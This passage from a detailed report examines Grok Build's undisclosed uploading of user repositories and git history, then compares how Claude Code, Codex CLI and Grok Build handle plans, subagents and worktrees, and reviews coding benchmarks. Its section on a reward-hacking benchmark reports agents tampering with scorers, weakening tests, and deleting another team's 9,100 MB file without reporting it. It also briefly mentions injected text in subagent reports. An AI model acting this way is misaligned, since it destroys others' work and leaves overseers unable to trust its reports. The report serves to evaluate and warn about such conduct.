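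When the agent read a `.env` file containing fake passwords, it sent them to the model unredacted. This was partly expected, because a cloud agent has to send the files it reads. But the harness also put the file's contents in an archive of the session and uploaded that archive to the company's storage on Google Cloud.

The second finding was more serious. cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files, but the harness still uploaded the repository as a git bundle, a single file that packs the tracked files together with their history. cereblab captured the bundle and recovered a marked file that the agent had never opened. The same thing happened with a second, unrelated repository. The uploaded history also includes any password that someone committed by mistake and later deleted.

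The upload also grew with the repository. In a test with 12 GB of random files, Grok Build had sent 5.10 GiB to storage and 192 KB to the model when cereblab stopped the run.

Grok Build's harness uploaded the repositories, so a more obedient model would not have prevented the upload. Many people concluded that the model had disobeyed the no-read instruction, but The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the capture doesn't show this, because the upload used a separate channel. In cereblab's control run, the text of an unread file didn't appear in anything sent to the model.

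Permissions wouldn't have stopped the upload either, since they check tool calls and the upload wasn't one. It would also have been hard to stop with a company firewall, because most of the captured uploads went to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, the same address as the model requests, and blocking it would have disabled the tool.

Users were most likely to try the "Improve the model" setting, but the uploads continued after cereblab turned it off. The setting controlled whether the company could train on the data, not whether the data left the machine.

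### How much is established

The captures are strong evidence that version 0.2.93 sent tracked files and git history to the company's storage, and that the server accepted them. cereblab didn't test whether it also sent files that git ignores, and found no evidence either way on whether the company trained models on the data. The researcher also retracted an early conclusion that the largest uploads had failed, because the measurement behind it missed some of the traffic.

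Other users' reports agree with this but are weaker evidence. Wetlink, a commenter on cereblab's report, found 339 queued uploads in the logs of a second Mac. They came from four folders, one of which was an entire home directory. In The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, two users said their logs showed what they believed were uploads of private repositories. Willison quotes another user who reported seeing the tool upload SSH keys, a password database and photos. A log entry shows that the harness queued an upload, but not exactly which files arrived.

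Some coverage went further than the evidence. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely wrote that the tool uploaded every file it could find in the local folder. The article also calls the `.env` files unencrypted, which is true only in the sense that the company could read them. The connection was encrypted, so cereblab needed mitmproxy to read the traffic.

The behaviour seems to have been unusual. cereblab found no repository uploads from Claude Code or Codex. In October, The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI, tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI three times each. It searched the traffic for planted markers and also for the signature of a git bundle, because git compresses files and a marker inside a bundle wouldn't show up as plain text. It found neither in any of the nine runs, though they used one prompt on one machine with default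 settings.

### The company's account

On 13 July, the same version 0.2.93 stopped uploading. cereblab ran it six more times and saw no storage requests, and the server now returned a setting that disabled uploads, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The company had changed this setting on its server, without users installing an update. The later version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so the company could have turned uploads back on in the same way.

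Musk promised the same day that all data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". He also said that keeping some data helped with debugging. Gergely objects that git history and password files are no use for debugging. His objection is probably too strong, because wetlink's logs show snapshots of the code before and after each turn, which would let an engineer replay a failed session. The snapshots would also make good training data. SpaceXAI hasn't explained why it needed the full history or why it collected the data by default.

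The company gave its fullest account two days later, in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. It said that during the early beta it retained data by default for everyone except customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it stores none of their prompts or code. It turned this default off for all users from 12 July and was deleting the data it had kept. It also said that users had always been able to disable uploads in the terminal tool, and that it had respected their choice.

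That last claim is partly true. wetlink found that the line `disable_codebase_upload = true` in the configuration file stopped the repository uploads, even when other settings were set to force them on. The guide bundled with the program also documented two settings that turned off the session archives. But cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the installation and quickstart material, so users might not have known to turn them off. According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had advertised that nothing from the codebase went to its servers during a session, which can't be true of any agent that uses a cloud model.

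eWeek reported in August that SpaceXAI said it had deleted the data, but that no independent audit had been published to confirm this. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that it was unclear how many users were affected, how long the company had kept the data, and whether anyone had looked at it. Developers who used the tool before 13 July should therefore replace any password or key that was in a tracked file, the git history or a file the agent read.

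The company now uses a consent screen to ask users whether it can keep their data to improve the product and the model, according to SpaceXSI's *Security*, last updated on 10 October. Users can change their answer with `/privacy` or in the settings. cereblab tested `/privacy` in July and found that it controlled what the company kept but not what the tool sent, so users who turn retention off still have to trust the company to discard the data.

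### What the published source can prove

SpaceXAI released the source code on 15 July, three days after the default changed. Gergely says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contrasted Grok Build with the open-source Codex on X, and that Musk replied by promising to publish the code.

In the first release, Willison found remnants of the code that uploaded files to Google Cloud. The function that had uploaded the session archive now only returned an error that the upload was unavailable. The Stochastic Parrot found the same error in a later copy, and no mention of git bundles or the `disable_codebase_upload` setting. The public code therefore no longer seems to contain the whole-repository upload or the setting that users had relied on to block it.

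This is good evidence about the published code, and a developer who compiles that code knows what is running. But most users install a program that the company compiled. To prove that this program came from the published source, an outsider would have to compile the source and get an identical file, which is known as a reproducible build.

That would be difficult here because the public repository is a periodic copy of an internal one, and the company seems to use different build software. Gergely quotes an engineer, Elliot Arledge, who found that the project's tests didn't compile with Cargo, Rust's standard build tool. There were more than 190 errors, of a kind that another build system, Bazel, allows. Once Arledge fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Musk promised to let outside reviewers check that published code matched what was running, but he was talking about the social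 network X, not Grok Build.

Source code also can't show what happens to data once it reaches a server, and the code was released as a single commit, so it couldn't show when the uploads began. Some uploading continued. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), which covers the 4 September release, describes "trace uploads" at the end of each turn. On exit, headless runs allow about 150 seconds or more for these uploads to finish. The notes don't specify what the traces contain or whether uploading them depends on the user's consent. In July, a similar archive included the contents of files the agent had read.

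The best check on an installed version is to repeat cereblab's test, which matters more since the harness changed on 30 November. With mitmproxy running and its certificate installed, these commands send a session's traffic through it:

```
export SSL_CERT_FILE="$HOME/.mitmproxy/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem"
export HTTPS_PROXY="http://localhost:8080"
grok --cwd test-repo -p "Reply OK. Do not read any files."
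```

The repository should contain only invented files and passwords. A clean result applies only to the version and account tested and the server's settings that day, so a company that relies on it should repeat the test after each update and periodically between updates.

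## How do Claude Code and Codex CLI handle plans, subagents and worktrees?

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, and Codex CLI is OpenAI's. Like Grok Build, both run a loop of model replies and tool calls, let the user plan before editing, and can delegate work to subagents. The three differ mostly in what each feature covers and what happens by default.

The details of Claude Code below come from Anthropic's pages of 23 and 24 November 2026 unless another date is given. The details of Codex CLI are older, mostly from May to July. The Grok Build settings are from before it moved to Cursor's harness.

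### Default permissions

A plan gate matters more in a tool that otherwise allows most actions. Grok Build starts in ask mode with the sandbox off. Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made this the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise customers still started in Manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is optional. Codex relies more on its sandbox. On 2 July, OpenAI listed three built-in sandbox profiles: `:read-only` stops commands from writing, `:workspace` lets them write in the project and temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the limits. Custom profiles block the network unless the user turns it on.

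### Planning before editing

Users enter Claude Code's plan mode by putting `/plan` before a prompt or by pressing Shift+Tab (three times from auto mode). A team can also make plan mode the default for a project. The model has an `EnterPlanMode` tool, so it can apparently start planning by itself, as in Grok Build.

Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. When Ronacher examined it in December 2025, the edit tool was still available during planning, so Anthropic seems to have tightened plan mode since. But the block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user could switch to bypass mode, Claude Code's equivalent of always-approve. The flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` therefore lifts the block, even though it only makes bypass mode available and doesn't turn it on. Grok Build is stricter because it rejects edit calls in every permission mode.

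For shell commands, the rule in Claude Code depends on the session:

| Terminal session | Shell commands during planning |
|---|---|
| Bypass mode is available | Run without a prompt or a review, with few exceptions |
| Auto mode is available (the usual case) | The classifier approves or blocks them |
| Neither is available | Claude Code asks, except for a built-in set of read-only commands |

Suppose the agent wants to run the tests while planning, and the test program saves a report in the project folder. In ask mode, Grok Build prompts the user unless they have already allowed that command. Claude Code's classifier would probably approve it. In either tool, running the tests adds a file to the project before the user has approved the plan.

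The gates differ most in how they treat subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code keeps subagents in plan mode while the main conversation is in it, whatever mode their own settings request. Agent teams, an experimental feature, are an exception and follow their own rules. In Grok Build, a general-purpose subagent can edit files while its parent is still planning. Claude Code is therefore safer for a user who wants nothing to change before approval, as long as bypass mode isn't available.

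Grok Build users correct a plan by commenting on individual lines, which the agent then uses to revise it. Claude Code users can press Ctrl+G and edit the plan themselves in a text editor. In the login example, the user could reorder the steps this way, but would have to notice without the agent's help that `jwtVerify` still has to come first. Claude Code users can also choose "No, keep planning" and describe what they want.

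Approving a plan in Claude Code also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The user can continue in auto mode or approve each edit by hand, whereas Grok Build returns to the mode that was active before. Shift+Tab usually leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so it's easy to approve one by mistake. To leave plan mode from the prompt, the user has to press Esc first.

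Claude Code has two further options for long plans. One clears the planning conversation when the user approves the plan, which frees most of the context window for the build. The other, added in August 2025 according to Anthropic's changelog, uses the larger Opus model for planning and the cheaper Sonnet for everything else.

Codex CLI also has a plan mode, which starts with `/plan`. To guarantee that Codex makes no edits, the user can select the `:read-only` profile, which only lets it inspect the project. Shell commands can't write files either, so the test program above couldn't save its report, and some test programs would probably fail. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that every subagent inherits the parent's sandbox policy, so the profile also blocks writes by subagents. The user has to allow writing again before the build can start.

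### Who decides to delegate

In Claude Code, the model chooses when to use a subagent, based on the request and a short description of each subagent. The user can name one in the prompt, or type `@` and pick it from a list to make sure it runs. Grok Build also leaves the decision to the model.

Codex is more restrictive about subagents. By default, it starts them only when the user asks, for example with "delegate this", and instructions in AGENTS.md can't override that default. A newer proactive mode lets the model start them without being asked. Vaughan described both modes in June.

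This affects anyone who moves a project between the tools. A line in AGENTS.md such as "use a subagent for each module" has no effect in Codex's default mode. In Grok Build, the same line may start a dozen subagents, and the user may not find out why until after they are billed.

### Types of subagent

Grok Build's `explore`, `plan` and `general-purpose` subagents have the same names as the main types in Claude Code, which also has some minor ones, such as a helper that answers questions about Claude Code.

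Claude Code saves tokens by starting Explore and Plan subagents without CLAUDE.md, the file that contains the project's standing instructions. An Explore subagent may therefore not receive a rule such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory" unless the main agent repeats it in the brief. General-purpose subagents do get the file.

Codex has `explorer`, `worker` and `default` subagents. When OpenAI made subagents generally available on 16 March 2026, Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found them very similar to Claude Code's but couldn't tell how `worker` differed from `default`. *Subagents*, a page in the documentation for the third-party library Codex SDK, describes `worker` as the subagent for implementation and fixes, and `default` as a general fallback.

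Developers can define their own subagent types in all three tools and choose a model for each type. They write these definitions as Markdown files for Claude Code and as TOML configuration files for Codex. In Claude Code, a subagent without a model setting normally uses its parent's model. A team can also require every subagent to use the same model, which is a simple way to limit costs.

### Limits on number and nesting

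Claude Code runs up to 20 subagents at once by default. A call to start another fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry, and the model can start more only when some have finished. Grok Build instead queues extra subagents. If a user asks for forty small jobs, Grok Build should get through all of them, while in Claude Code the main agent has to keep track of the jobs that didn't start.

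Subagents in Claude Code can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. If the main agent starts three subagents and each of those starts three more, down to the third layer, the total is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. Only 20 can run at once, but there's no limit on how many a session can start in total.

By default, Codex allows six open threads and one layer of subagents, so subagents can't start others. OpenAI advises users to keep the one-layer limit unless they have a specific need for more, because with deeper nesting a broad instruction could lead to repeated rounds of delegation. The six-thread limit still applies if the user raises the depth, but it doesn't stop the extra rounds from using tokens. Vaughan's account of Grok Build contained several errors, but the defaults in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, May 2026) match OpenAI's.

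For batches of similar jobs, Codex has a separate tool that starts workers from a CSV file. Each worker gets 30 minutes by default.

### Messages between agents

A Claude Code subagent normally reports only to the conversation that started it. The main agent can send it a follow-up message, even after it has finished, and the subagent continues with its full history. But Explore and Plan subagents run only once, and the main agent can't resume them.

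In Claude Code, agents that need to talk to one another can form an agent team, in which each member is a separate session. Anthropic says teammates communicate directly, without going through the lead session. Agent teams are off by default. In Grok Build, ordinary subagents can message each other.

In Codex, the parent agent has tools to send input to a subagent, wait for it, resume it and close it. The user can also switch to a subagent's thread with `/agent` to see what it's doing (Vaughan, *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation*, May 2026).

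A subagent's report can contain text that someone planted in a web page or file to mislead an agent. Claude Code scans each report before the main agent reads it, and adds a warning if the report imitates the harness's messages or mentions settings that skip permissions. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, so permissions and the sandbox still have to stop a harmful command.

### Worktrees

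Claude Code and Grok Build both create a worktree with the `--worktree` flag, but they start from different versions of the code:

| | Claude Code | Grok Build |
|---|---|---|
| Location | `.claude/worktrees/` inside the project | `~/.grok/worktrees/` |
| Starting point | Default branch on the remote server | Current HEAD |
| Uncommitted changes | Not included | Included |
| Checkout | New branch, such as `worktree-quote` | Detached HEAD |
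| Ignored files, such as `.env` | Only those that `.worktreeinclude` lists | Apparently not included |
| Merging | Up to the user | Up to the user |

Claude Code's starting point gives each agent a clean copy of the team's shared code. It also leaves out any commits the developer hasn't pushed. Suppose the developer of the online shop has just changed `shippingCost` and committed the change locally. An agent in a new Claude Code worktree would still see the old function and might write code that calls it the old way. This setting makes new worktrees start from the developer's current commit instead:

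```
{ "worktree": { "baseRef": "head" } }
```

Even then, Claude Code doesn't copy uncommitted changes, whereas Grok Build does. Copying them is better for finishing work in progress, but a clean start is better for independent tasks.

Merging takes one fewer step in Claude Code than in Grok Build. The worktree in Claude Code already has its own branch, so once the agent has committed its work, the developer can run `git merge worktree-quote` in the main checkout. Grok Build users first have to create a branch from the detached HEAD.

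Subagents share the main agent's directory by default in Claude Code, as they apparently do in Grok Build. The user can ask Claude Code to "use worktrees for your agents", or a developer can make isolation permanent for a particular type of subagent:

```
---
name: refactorer
description: Applies mechanical refactors across many files
isolation: worktree
---
```

With this file in place, the model doesn't have to request a worktree. When the main agent writes a function and then starts this subagent to test it, the new worktree contains the function only if the main agent has committed it and `baseRef` is set to `"head"`.

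Claude Code also checks that an isolated agent stays in its worktree. Anthropic describes four checks, which block edits to files in the main checkout, commands that run there, commands that redirect git there, and commands too unclear to verify. The checks don't track every file that a shell command writes, so `cp` can still copy a file into the main checkout. Preventing that requires a sandbox or a permission rule.

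When a session ends, Claude Code removes an unnamed worktree that contains no work and asks the user about one that does. It also removes a subagent's worktree if the subagent made no changes. A periodic clean-up deletes older ones but keeps any with changed files or unpushed commits. Worktrees created by scripts stay on the disk until someone removes them, because nobody is there to answer the question when the session ends.

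For Codex, OpenAI offers worktrees in its desktop app, which the anonymous guide *Codex Desktop App* covers. In the terminal, a developer can create one with git and start Codex inside it:

```
git worktree add -b quote ../shop-quote
cd ../shop-quote
codex
```

The `:workspace` profile then limits writing to that directory and temporary folders, which helps keep two agents from changing each other's files. A commit may need extra permission, though, because a linked worktree stores its history in the original repository's `.git` folder, which is outside that directory.

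### Which tool had each feature first

Claude Code had all three features before Grok Build. Anthropic's changelog lists improvements to plan mode on 24 June 2025, so the mode is at least that old. Claude Code added custom subagents on 24 July 2025, but its tool for delegating tasks, now called Agent, could already edit files and run commands in April 2025.

Claude Code 2.1.49, released on 19 February 2026, added the `--worktree` flag and let subagents work in temporary worktrees. The `isolation: worktree` setting arrived the next day. Codex's subagents became generally available in March, and Grok Build launched on 14 May, twelve weeks after Claude Code's worktree release.

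Some launch coverage nevertheless called worktree isolation "absent from every direct competitor", and Digital Applied said much the same. Another claim was that Claude Code's subagents could only share one workspace. The changelog disproves both claims for Claude Code. The copy with the February entries dates from 30 April, two weeks before the launch, so Anthropic can't have added them in response to Grok Build's launch. Anthropic's *Week 19 · May 4–8, 2026* (2026) shows that the company was already refining the feature that week by letting users choose where new worktrees start.

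The claims would have been roughly right in January 2026 and may have come from older comparisons. Claude Code's subagents do share a workspace unless someone requests otherwise, but that doesn't set Grok Build apart.

The claim about Codex CLI is harder to dismiss, because the global subagent settings that Vaughan listed in May control the number of threads, the nesting depth and the running time, but not the working directory. Codex users could still run several sessions in worktrees they had made themselves, as Claude Code users did before February. On 18 February, the day before the new flag appeared, Anthropic fixed two bugs that affected people who ran Claude Code inside a git worktree.

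### What Grok Build adopted

Several of Grok Build's later changes closely follow Claude Code's. By 16 July, Anthropic had documented that a subagent from a plugin can't bring its own hooks or MCP servers or set its own permission mode. Eight days later, xAI introduced the same three restrictions.

Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) dates Claude Code's adjustable limits on the number and nesting of subagents to 21 July. Grok Build got a setting for nesting on 27 July and one for the number of subagents, `GROK_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS`, on 6 August. Claude Code's equivalent of the latter is `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS`. Claude Code also had automatic worktree clean-up first, as Anthropic was already improving it in April and xAI's first code for it dates from July.

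This suggests that xAI followed Claude Code's releases closely, although some of the similarities may be coincidence. Any tool that starts many subagents will eventually need a limit, and Codex had one by early May. In July 2025 Anthropic fixed subagents' "unintended access" to the delegation tool as a bug, but in June 2026 it released nested subagents as a feature, according to its *What's new* (2026).

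Grok Build's main remaining practical differences are comments on individual lines of a plan, a queue for extra subagents, and worktrees that include unfinished work. Its edit gate also stays active in always-approve mode, but this is less useful because the gate doesn't fully cover subagents.

### Switching between the tools

Grok Build reads its competitors' instruction files, so Claude Code users can start using it without rewriting CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md is a better place for shared instructions when a team uses several tools, because Codex and Grok Build read it and Claude Code can load it too.

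An instruction such as "run the tests before finishing" means the same in any tool, so it is easier to move between tools than a permission setting, which depends on the harness that enforces it. A company that relies on its Claude Code policy file, for example, still has to block always-approve separately in Grok Build.

Grok Build looks for custom subagents in `.grok/agents/`, and a file copied there from Claude Code may contain fields that Grok Build handles differently or doesn't recognise. If `isolation: worktree` had no effect, the subagent would edit the shared directory without warning. A user can test this by having the subagent create a file in a scratch project and checking where it appears.

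A user coming from Claude Code will probably notice the permission prompts first, because Grok Build requires approval for many commands that Claude Code's classifier would have approved. Switching to always-approve removes the prompts without adding a classifier, so Grok Build's auto mode is closer to Claude Code's behavior.

### The three tools side by side

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Grok Build |
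|---|---|---|---|
| Edits during planning | Blocked, unless bypass mode is available | Blocked with `:read-only` | Blocked, except in `plan.md` |
| Shell commands during planning | Classifier or user decides, unless bypass mode is available | Can't write with `:read-only` | Follow the permission mode |
| Subagents during planning | Stay in plan mode | Keep the parent's sandbox policy | Can edit files |
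| Delegation by default | Model decides | User has to ask | Model decides |
| Main subagent types | Explore, Plan, general-purpose | `explorer`, `worker`, `default` | `explore`, `plan`, `general-purpose` |
| Default number at once | 20 | 6 | Not documented |
| Default nesting | 3 layers | 1 layer | Not documented |
| Separate model for a subagent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct messages between agents | In agent teams | Parent to subagent | Between subagents |
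| Worktrees | `--worktree`, or per subagent | Desktop app, or plain git | `--worktree`, or per subagent |
| Sandbox | Optional | Three built-in profiles | Off by default |

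## Do written plans and parallel agents lead to better code?

In published tests, telling a coding agent to plan first usually changes its success rate by only a few percentage points, and a bad plan can be worse than none. Several agents can split up independent tasks, but two agents building related features did much worse than one agent building both. No public test seems to have measured any of this in Grok Build, so the evidence comes from other harnesses.

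### The 70.8 per cent quoted at launch

Some coverage of the May launch credited Grok Build with 70.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the agent gets the description and a copy of the project from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether its patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

The score belongs to an older model, grok-code-fast-1, which came out nine months before Grok Build. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it in August 2025, and xAI said it had used "our own internal harness". According to Verdent's *grok code fast 1*, xAI's documentation now treats that name as an alias for grok-build-0.1, the model the terminal tool launched on, which may explain the mix-up. The alias only sends requests for the old model to the newer one, so the newer model would need its own test.

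SWE-bench Verified also covers a narrow kind of work, with one issue at a time, one programming language and no user to answer questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, now tracks a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and explains why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The newer benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The centre runs every model in the same simple harness because comparing results from developers' own harnesses wouldn't be fair.

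How much the harness matters is clear from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, who compared open models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses:

| Harness | Qwen3-32B | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Claude Code | 23.2% | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode | 18.4% | 8.4% | 35.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 37.6% | 20.4% |

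SWE-Lego is Qwen3-32B further trained on recorded sessions from OpenHands, an open-source harness. The training helped in three of the four harnesses but hurt in OpenCode, which can't parse the format SWE-Lego uses for tool calls. This supports the idea that Grok Build includes other agents' tools because models work best with the ones they were trained on. Large commercial models may adapt better than these small ones. Still, a score from before 30 November may not hold for Grok Build now that it runs on Cursor's harness.

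### The newest scores

Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives these results for coding and terminal work:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (hours of terminal work) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

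Grok 4.7 scores about the same as its rivals on DeepSWE but about 20 points below Fable 5.1 on the long terminal tasks, which are the closest of the three to the work Grok Build is meant for. It costs $6 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The models ran at different effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers. Grok 4.7 used its "high" setting on DeepSWE and "extra high" on the rest, while the two rivals ran at their maximum. The announcement doesn't name the harness. It also leaves GPT-6 Astra out of the coding results, although it compares Grok 4.7 with that model on office work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

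CursorBench results deserve extra caution because Cursor designed the benchmark and now has the same owner as Grok. handyai reported in *Model Drop* that Cursor withdrew Grok 4.5's CursorBench result when the model came out in July, after disclosing that a copy of Cursor's own code had got into the training data. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, but SpaceXAI didn't say in its announcement whether the code is still in the training data.

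The benchmark version also affects the scores. Grok 4.5 scored 83.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a reader who missed the change to version 4.0 would think that Grok had become much worse. On DeepSWE, according to handyai, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0 per cent on version 1.0, which the developers ran themselves, and 53 per cent on the neutral version 1.1. Grok 4.7's score of 71.0 per cent is also from version 1.1, so the model seems to have improved a lot since July.

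Cursor reports slightly different scores for Grok 4.7, with 37.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 48.6 per cent on the newer CursorBench 4.1. A difference of 0.4 points on the same test is too small to matter.

### Cheating in half the runs

A benchmark that counts passing tests can't distinguish a real fix from a trick that satisfies the tests. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. It includes a benchmark that scores agents by the share of runs in which they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

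*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs. Of the 20 models in the benchmark, only Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher rate, 62.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free space in a build cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

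The margins of error are wide because there were only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1 per cent. The order of models with similar rates is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 4 per cent and 51 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

Every scenario in this test has to contain a tempting shortcut, so the result doesn't mean that Grok 4.7 cheats in half of all everyday coding sessions. The test also measured the model without Grok Build's permission prompts, which could stop some of the behaviour. In ask mode, Grok Build would prompt the user before the agent ran `rm` on that file, although the user would have to know that another team needed it. With always-approve, or in a script, the user wouldn't get the chance to refuse.

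Developers who use Grok 4.7 should be most careful with `/goal`, which keeps the agent working until reviewer subagents agree that it has succeeded. An agent with the goal "all tests pass" can fix the code, or it can weaken the tests. This command shows whether it changed any existing tests, if the project keeps them in a folder called `tests`:

```
git diff main -- tests/
```

A change there may be perfectly legitimate, but it's worth reading before the rest of the diff.

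### Why model scores don't settle the question

Grok 4.7's CursorBench score depends on the model, the harness, the effort setting and the time limit together. Even if the agent wrote a plan before every task, measuring the plan's effect would require running the same setup without one. A comparison of one agent with six also needs to give both sides the same total number of tokens. Otherwise, the six might do better simply because they used more computation.

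Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Plan Mode, subagents or worktrees lead to better code in Grok Build. Researchers can't yet judge from finished work instead, because in August the tracking site Amplifying couldn't detect any commits on public GitHub projects that provably came from Grok Build.

A team could run its own comparison, because Grok Build has had switches for most of these features. The `--no-plan` flag turns off planning, and setting `GROK_SUBAGENTS` to 0 turns off subagents. But the team would need nearly 400 runs of each setup to reliably tell a 50 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, or somewhat fewer if both setups attempt the same tasks. Ten tasks would reveal only a very large difference.

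### What a plan adds

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of planning. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source research harness, on issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, using four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). SWE-agent's instructions normally include a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study compares this plan with seven alternatives, including no plan, plans with a phase missing or added, and a plan with the phases reordered.

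All four models solved more issues with the standard plan than with no plan. Removing a phase lowered the success rate, even when the agent usually skipped that phase. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. More surprisingly, some sensible additions to the plan also made results worse. Running the project's existing tests at the start is good practice for a human developer, but telling the agent to do it could lower the success rate, particularly when the instruction didn't fit the way the model normally worked.

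Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the agents followed the plan:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, in any order. Order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things that aren't in the plan. Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and submits, without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. It has done two of four phases, so coverage and order are both 0.5. Fidelity is 1, because it added nothing. The compliance score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

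None of the models followed the plan perfectly. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, while Devstral-small did the phases in order but added a lot of other work. Compliance was generally higher in the runs that solved the issue, which may be partly because hard issues make agents less likely both to follow the plan and to succeed. Comparing runs with and without a plan avoids this problem because the agents attempted the same issues in both.

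The study supports having a plan, but it tested a general routine that would suit almost any bug, while Grok Build's Plan Mode produces a plan for one particular task. The planning experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues is closer to Plan Mode. In one condition, the model received an issue and started work immediately. In the other, it first wrote a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code, then got the plan back with an instruction to follow it.

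*SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark for how well agents' code holds up as they keep extending it, includes a similar comparison in Codex CLI. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) used one prompt that simply asked the agent to solve the task and another that told it to plan before coding. These are the success rates from both works:

| Test | Model and harness | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nebius-30B in Claude Code | 46.0% | 48.4% |
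| SWE-bench Verified | Nebius-30B in OpenCode | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nex-N1 in Claude Code | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nex-N1 in OpenCode | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex CLI | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 28.1% | 24.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, agents that planned solved 9 to 12 more of the 500 issues than agents that didn't. Any one of these gains could be luck, though all four comparisons favored planning. The planning agents also got extra turns to write the plan, beyond the 100 every agent had for the repair, so some of the benefit may come from spending more time on the problem.

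On SlopCodeBench, planning lowered one solve rate for two of the three models but raised another by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all three. The models ran at a high reasoning effort, so they probably made plans even without being told to. This fits Nadeem's view that better models weaken the case for formal planning, but a test of three models using one line in a prompt is weak evidence for it.

Who writes the plan may matter more than whether there is one. Thangarajah and colleagues also had stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, write plans for the smaller ones to carry out, and found much larger gains. Those gains aren't purely from planning, because a strong model that has read the code may put the diagnosis in the plan and leave the weaker model little to do but write the fix. The result still supports planning with an expensive model and building with a cheap one, which Claude Code offers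 as an option. Grok Build users could try the same by choosing a stronger model for the `plan` subagent.

A strong planner can also be wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a planning method that sometimes sent the agent after a problem that didn't exist. An agent without a plan might have made the same wrong guess, but it could have dropped the guess after the first test result because it would have had no instruction in its context to keep going.

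### Keeping the agent to the plan

After approval, Grok Build's plan is just text that the model can reread. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares this approach with a stricter one. In the looser version, the model writes a plan and then works through an ordinary loop of actions and results. In the stricter version, the harness follows the plan's structure, so the loop varies with the kind of plan.

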